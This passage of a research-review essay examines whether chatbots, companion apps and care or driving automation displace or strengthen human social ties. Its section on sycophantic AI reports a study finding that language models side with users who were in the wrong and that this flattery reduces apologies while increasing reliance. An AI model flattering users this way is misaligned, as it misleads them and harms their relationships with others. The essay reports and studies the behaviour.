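Experiments avoid self-selection because researchers decide who uses the chatbot. According to Raveendhran and Foulk, De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that users underestimated how much the apps helped. This is encouraging for people with nobody to talk to, but relief after a conversation does not show how chatbot use affects people's social lives over months.

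Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The word games took the same time but involved no conversation. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

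After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and someone to talk to than the players did, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. The early difference is similar to the finding that employees missed company after working with AI a lot, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot had satisfied the users' need for people. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of almost half a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed smaller harms or benefits.

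### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test how AI affects people's social lives by taking it away from those who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half to do so for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

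Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the control group. If the groups had started out equally lonely, the average person without AI would have ended up less lonely than about 54 percent of the control group. Those who gave up AI also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more supported. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, though the gap between the groups in socialising time grew over the two weeks. Their working time did not change.

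Two weeks after the ban ended, the participants who had been under it were still less lonely than the control group. They reported using AI less than the control group, but the usage data that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

Of these people, 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they could not ask an AI. According to the displacement view, AI will take over small requests like these. The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

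However, only 7.7 percent of the participants' descriptions of their social lives mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 9.2 percent mentioned fewer distractions or more free time. Giving up any absorbing app might have had some of the same effect.

Participants also knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness, so those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to notice benefits. In the control group, 26 percent dropped out, compared with 14 percent of those who gave up AI for two weeks. The researchers adjusted for this, and their estimates changed little.

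### Chatbots that take the user's side

After a quarrel, a chatbot is less likely than a friend to say that you were wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models on requests for advice and similar messages, and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did. The messages included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases on average.

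Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see what such flattery does. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. Flattered participants were more convinced that they were right. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined quarrels and 10 percent in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50 percent after flattery.

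Those differences are between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones. No group thought the quarrel over alone or got neutral replies. The researchers tried writing some, but readers often took them as agreement. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. An advocate of the hopeful view could use the same figures to argue that an honest chatbot would help people make up.

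In one experiment, researchers told half of the participants that the reply came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed person more than the AI, but flattery affected both groups equally. A flattering friend could therefore do as much harm as a flattering chatbot, but few friends flatter as often or are available at any hour. Participants also rated flattering replies as better and were 13 percent more inclined to come back for advice. Companies that train chatbots on user ratings therefore have little reason to make them more critical.

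The other person in the quarrel is worse off too. They usually don't know about the chatbot, so when no apology comes, they will naturally conclude that the user isn't sorry.

Some people do use a chatbot to understand the other side of a disagreement. The Next Web describes a theatre company's controller who found that ChatGPT helped him see how he and his wife might have misread each other. He credited this to therapy, which had taught him to use AI without looking for validation. Cheng's experiments suggest that people without such preparation will prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

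### Who would have listened otherwise?

Zhao's experiment is the best evidence that AI displaces human support, because some participants who lost their AI turned to people they could have asked all along. The month-long study of personal conversations also suggests displacement, but only in what people say they would do. Guingrich and Graziano's trial and the relief that companion apps bring are consistent with the idea that chatbots fill a gap, or at least do little harm in the short run. None of these results show what happens to people who have no friends to call.

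In Zhao's study, 8.8 percent of the descriptions reported that social life had worsened or changed in both good and bad ways during the two weeks without AI. Some of these participants may have had only the AI to talk to, so separate results for isolated people would be useful here too. Researchers could use a year of call and message logs, shared with consent, to check whether people with friends heard from them less.

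The evidence for the displacement view is stronger here than it was at work, where contact between colleagues held steady or grew over several months. But it consists of a small effect over two weeks and people's stated preferences, which is far from showing that chatbots are greatly reducing people's social contact. Cheng's critical chatbot, which may have encouraged apologies, gives the hopeful view some support, but the people in Shi's experiments who changed their minds about human listeners did so by talking to a human. The sceptical view remains untested, since researchers asked people how lonely they were and whom they would confide in, but not how much they trusted their friends.

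## Do people care less for others when a machine can do the caring?

When someone turns to a chatbot after a bad day, friends and relatives who hear about it have to decide whether to get in touch as well. If machines take the place of other people, friends will get in touch less often, even when the person would have welcomed a call. If machines can build trust between people, they will relieve carers of exhausting work and leave them more patient, or comfort people who then treat others more kindly. The sceptical view doesn't predict how often people will get in touch, but it implies that a grieving colleague can't learn from a chatbot's sympathy who at work cares, so anyone who leaves the comforting to the chatbot misses a chance to show that they care.

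A machine can take over a care task without providing the attention that goes with it. A care worker who no longer has to lift a resident out of bed may have more time to notice that he is frightened. His daughter may notice less if she assumes that a robot is watching him.

### Leaving the comforting to ChatGPT

In *Go Cry to Gpt*, Shastry and Gray (2026) ran four preregistered studies to test for empathy offloading, in which people leave comforting others to an AI system. In the first, people who thought AI more capable of empathy were more willing to leave the empathising to it. This correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the willingness, since people who dread emotional conversations have a reason to hope that ChatGPT is good at them. In the second, the researchers varied how they portrayed AI, and people who saw it as more empathic became more willing to offload.

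Participants in the other two studies became less willing to empathise with someone after learning that a language model had already given that person emotional support. *Go Cry to GPT*, the preprint on the same work, adds that they made less effort to see things from the person's point of view in the third study and offered fewer empathic replies in the fourth. The conference abstract also lists weaker intentions to help and less time spent on comforting. Because the studies measured replies as well as intentions, the finding does not rest only on what people said they would do. The abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their size, so they don't show whether someone in need of support would get a slightly shorter message from a friend or none at all.

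People may also hold back when another person has already helped. A neighbour who hears that someone's sister has stayed all weekend may reasonably put off a visit. Testing whether AI has an effect of its own would require three groups, told that the person had talked to nobody, to ChatGPT or to a friend. If a friend's help reduced the replies as much as ChatGPT's did, participants would be reacting to hearing that the person had already had support, regardless of the source.

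Holding back because another friend has already rung would have different consequences from holding back because a chatbot is available. Suppose someone with bad news has four friends, each with a 50 percent chance of ringing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody rings is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If one friend rings and the other three then become less likely to, the person has still heard from a friend. But if all four know about the chatbot and their chances drop to 30 percent each, the chance that nobody rings rises to 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, about four times as high.

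Friends can hold back in this way only if they know about the chatbot. If the person confides only in the chatbot, friends have nothing to respond to. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, a theoretical chapter, predicts that both losses will occur together. People who want comfort will go to AI because asking a friend is an imposition and often brings unwelcome advice, and those who might have given it will be glad to avoid uncomfortable and tiring work. The chapter offers one way to avoid this, which is to use AI only to reinforce human empathy.

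Shastry and Gray's experiments support the prediction about people who give comfort, but their participants read about a person in distress whose help they did not expect to need later. Shastry is running a three-week diary study of romantic couples in which one or both partners talk to ChatGPT about their problems. Couples are a harder test for empathy offloading because a partner who stops listening will usually face the consequences.

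### People who comfort others regularly

Peer supporters help people in distress, often drawing on their own troubles. Sim and Choo (2026), in *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, interviewed 20 trained peer supporters in Singapore, 13 of whom had experienced burnout, mental illness or suicidal thoughts. The work wore them out. One found it draining to go over the wording of a message three or four times before sending it. Another sometimes turned people away when their own life was difficult. Several learned to take breaks only after they burned out, because their organisations did little more than remind them to look after themselves.

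So the supporters had good reasons to welcome some help from a machine. Some thought AI could draft replies for them to edit, suggest phrasing or summarise earlier conversations. One rated crises from one to ten and thought AI might help with those up to about three. Above that, the supporter said, people "see the letters but won't be reading". Supporters rejected AI as a substitute for a person in complex or dangerous cases. They worried less about whether AI sounded empathic than about who would be responsible, because if it misread a message, a supporter would still have to notice the mistake and deal with the result.

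Those who saw a use for AI wanted to give it some of the wording but judge for themselves how someone was doing. The two are hard to separate, because supporters work out what the other person needs partly by choosing their words. Sim and Choo report in a second paper, *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), that overly directive suggestions could shift responsibility away from the supporter and make the human presence harder to see.

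AI does seem able to improve the messages themselves. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which peer supporters on a mental health platform received AI suggestions. Readers often rated the resulting messages as more empathic than those people had written alone. But as with smart replies, a warmer message isn't evidence that the sender paid more attention. A supporter could have used the suggestion to understand the other person better, or pasted it in and moved on to the next conversation.

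The supporters in Singapore had chosen to comfort strangers, so they are probably less tempted than most people to hand the caring to a machine. They were also describing what they would want from AI, which may differ from what they would do. People who object in principle to handing over a difficult conversation may still do it when they are tired.

### Two cars on a narrow road

Researchers can directly observe whether people give way to strangers on the road, though this is a much smaller kindness than comforting a friend. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars over the internet, seeing the road through a camera on each car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single lane. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, with more for reaching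 the other end sooner and nothing after 30 seconds. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75 percent. Each pair played ten rounds.

Economists call this the game of chicken. Suppose a driver who swerves earns 6, whatever the other does, and a driver who goes straight earns 10 if the other swerves. If neither swerves, they crash and earn nothing. The drivers do best by taking turns swerving, which earns each of them 16 over two rounds, compared with 12 if both always swerve. But to start taking turns, one driver has to swerve first and trust the other to swerve next time.

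The main experiment included 240 of the 300 participants. Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once in front of an obstacle and left the rest to the driver. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver had not. Some had both, and some had neither. Half of the pairs could also send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which drivers took turns, without messages | With messages |
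|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Drivers with automatic braking also did more one-sided favours, in which exactly one driver gave way. Without messages, this happened in 48.6 percent of rounds, compared with 34.6 percent without assistance and 4.7 percent with automatic steering.

Automatic steering changed what the drivers stood to gain. If both go straight, the cars now swerve. Suppose this lowers each driver's earnings by only 1, because it happens so late. Going straight then earns 10 if the other driver swerves and 9 if not, while giving way still earns 6, so neither driver has a reason to give way. If both go straight, each earns 9 a round, more than the average of 8 from taking turns. The real drivers with automatic steering also earned more than anyone else, including the pairs who took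 turns. It seems harsh to call them selfish, since giving way would have helped the other driver very little.

But money does not explain everything. In cars with both systems, the automatic swerve took more time than a voluntary one, so taking turns would again have earned the most. Yet drivers who could send messages took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent when they had automatic braking alone. Shirado and colleagues think people stopped treating the road as a shared problem once they knew they could not crash head-on. Drivers with automatic steering approached each other faster and sent a message only 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for drivers without assistance. Those who sent one often sped past before the other driver could read it.

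Automatic braking therefore helps drivers consider each other, because it stops the cars in time and gives both drivers a moment to see what the other wants, whereas automatic steering makes it unnecessary to look. This was a loss to the drivers, who were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them, regardless of how much they themselves had earned.

Christakis cites this work as evidence that a machine's influence continues after the machine is removed. In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs had automatic steering for five rounds, were told about the change, and then drove without it. They did not start giving way significantly more often. Another 15 pairs got automatic steering halfway through and quickly stopped giving way. The lasting effect is important if it is real, but 15 pairs and five rounds are limited evidence. The drivers also kept the same partner, who had just spent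 five rounds heading straight for them, so they may have learned what to expect from that person and might have given way to somebody new.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, which compared robot cars on a real track with virtual cars, using 120 new pairs of people. Real surroundings led people to communicate more and return each other's favours. Automatic steering again made them more self-interested, and this effect outweighed the benefit of the real surroundings.

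### Machines that seem to have feelings

Automatic steering did something that drivers would otherwise have done for each other. Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that a machine can make people treat others worse just by seeming to have feelings, even if it doesn't take over anything people do for each other.

Earlier research found that people judge a category by whatever example they have in mind. For instance, after thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less. A machine that seems to understand emotions seems more human to people, although they still think it has less of a mind than a real person. If they then think of the machine and people as roughly the same kind of thing, their idea of people shifts towards the machine, and they see people as slightly less human.

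This works only if the example seems typical enough. Kim and McGill mention a study in which people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, who was too exceptional to count as the same sort of athlete. A machine with superhuman powers should likewise make people seem more human by contrast.

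In one of the five main experiments in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025), 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or leap over obstacles. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind, and were more willing to support replacing employees' hot meals with meal-replacement shakes, housing staff in tiny capsules and making them wear trackers. In another, with 451 people, watching the robot dance led viewers to see people as less human when the robot's abilities were ordinary. As the theory predicts, the effect reversed when the researchers said that the robot had X-ray and infrared vision.

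A third experiment, with 651 participants, tested whether any impressive machine would lead people to see others as less human. It compared a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions with a program that makes medical diagnoses, using a simple survey tool as the control. Only the therapy program had this effect.

The last two experiments tested choices involving money. In one, 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. They also read a news story about harsh working conditions at Amazon, then chose whether to enter for a chance to win a $25 gift card for Amazon or for Costco. Those who read about emotionally gifted AI were more likely to pick Amazon. In the other, 331 people read about a company's virtual assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of its human customer service staff. They were less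 likely to donate if the assistant was described as good with emotions.

Another possible explanation for the donations is that people who read that a company's software can soothe angry customers may conclude that the human staff have an easier job and need less support. That would be closer to empathy offloading than to seeing the staff as less human. The gift cards are better evidence that people see workers as less human, because an article about AI in general gives no reason to think that Amazon's workers are better off. Still, buying from a company with a bad reputation is a very mild form of mistreatment, and participants only watched or read about the machines rather than talking to one for months.

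LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) passes on advice that companies should stress how AI differs from people, point out its non-human abilities and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. The example of the robot with X-ray vision supports this advice, but a company that wants its chatbot to feel like a friend has little reason to follow it.

### Does comfort from a machine make people kinder?

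Feeling understood, even by a machine, may make someone more patient with the next person. *Spillover of Empathy* (Che, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a trial designed to test this with 450 to 600 people. Participants talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. Some tell a very empathic chatbot about a recent personal experience, some tell a less empathic one, and the rest discuss a neutral topic. Comparing the first two groups shows what the empathy adds, and the neutral group helps to separate this from the effect of talking about oneself.

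The researchers then measure how much participants will do for a stranger. Each participant states the longest time, from 0 to 15 minutes, that they would spend on a writing task to help another participant. The computer may then draw a time at random. If the drawn time is no longer than the stated limit, the participant has to help for that long. Otherwise, they don't help. Participants therefore have good reason to answer truthfully. Someone willing to give five minutes might have to help for eight if they say ten, or miss the chance to help for four if they say two. The researchers also rate the quality of the help and record donations to a charity.

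The registration, last updated in May 2026, lists 2 September as the end date and contains no results. With 150 to 200 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so finding no effect would not rule out a smaller one.

Cheng's experiment on real quarrels found that flattery made people less willing to apologise, which gives some reason to doubt that AI comfort will make people kinder. According to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, Cheng described the flattered participants as more self-centred. But a chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that the other person is to blame, and Che and colleagues measure help for a stranger with whom the participant has no quarrel. Both results could be true if AI comfort makes people more generous in general but less so towards the person they are angry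 with.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

These experiments mostly concern brief encounters with strangers. In a nursing home, staff look after the same people for years, and managers decide which tasks a machine takes over. Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that managers would use robots to cut staff, leaving residents with less human contact. Japan is a good place to check this prediction because its nursing homes have used care robots for longer than those almost anywhere else.

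Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used a 2017 survey to study hundreds of Japanese nursing homes. The robots included devices that help staff lift residents, walking aids and bed monitors. A well-run home may both buy robots and keep its staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would have been misleading. The researchers instead used differences in subsidies between prefectures (Japan's regional governments). From 2015, some prefectures typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, and they differed in how many robots they planned to support. A home's location therefore affected its chance of having robots, however well it was managed. This is similar to the lottery in Hohenstein's study of smart replies, except that the subsidies were not assigned at random. Prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar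 beforehand, but they could have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

Japanese care homes that adopted robots found it easier to keep staff, and they employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. This contradicts Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction that homes would use robots to cut staff, but cuts were unlikely in Japan. The government sets minimum staffing ratios, and the homes in the study are non-profit by law. Care workers are also scarce, with about twice as many job offers per applicant as the national average, so managers who can't fill their posts have little reason to cut them. A commercial chain in a country without minimum staffing ratios might still use robots to cut staff.

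More staff could still pay less attention to residents, so it matters how they spend their time. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, asked homes which tasks robots performed and how this changed. Employment and retention rose as homes adopted robots, most clearly for monitoring robots and for care workers on non-regular contracts. As robots did more of the tasks they were designed for, care workers shifted effort to what the researchers call "human touch" tasks.

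Homes with robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when someone lies in one position for too long. Both suggest that staff were attentive, because staff are more likely to restrain residents they have no time to watch, and residents who can't move need someone to turn them. However, Lee and colleagues also found more falls in homes with mobility robots, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more with the robots' help. These results are correlations, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the subsidies provide.

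The result for monitoring robots is the most surprising, because these robots take over watching residents, which seems close to paying attention to them. When a sensor covers several beds, a night worker doesn't have to check on people who are asleep and can spend longer with someone who is awake and upset. But a resident who used to enjoy those checks might miss them, and data on restraints and pressure ulcers wouldn't show that.

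The studies also did not measure family visits, so they cannot show whether relatives come less often when a home has robots. The Sharkeys imagined a family that stops worrying about Granny because she has a robot to talk to, and this could happen even in a home where the staff had become more attentive. Many homes ask visitors to sign in, so researchers could compare those records before and after the subsidies, in prefectures that planned many robots and in those that planned few. Companion robots would be the most interesting to study, since a relative is more likely to feel replaced by something that talks than by a hoist. Some designers try to keep their robots from replacing relatives. According to APS, ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, prompts its users to contact their loved ones, but more calls may not lead to more visits.

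People comforted others less when a machine had already done so, and gave way less when a machine could prevent a crash. This is the strongest support for the displacement view in this section, and researchers observed some of the behaviour directly. The nursing homes and the cars with automatic braking favour the hopeful view, because there a machine took over a task and people used the time for each other. The harm appears to arise when a machine also takes over the attention people give each other, though the Japanese monitoring robots are an exception. The sceptical view again went untested, because none of these researchers asked the people in need whether they trusted their friends or carers any less.
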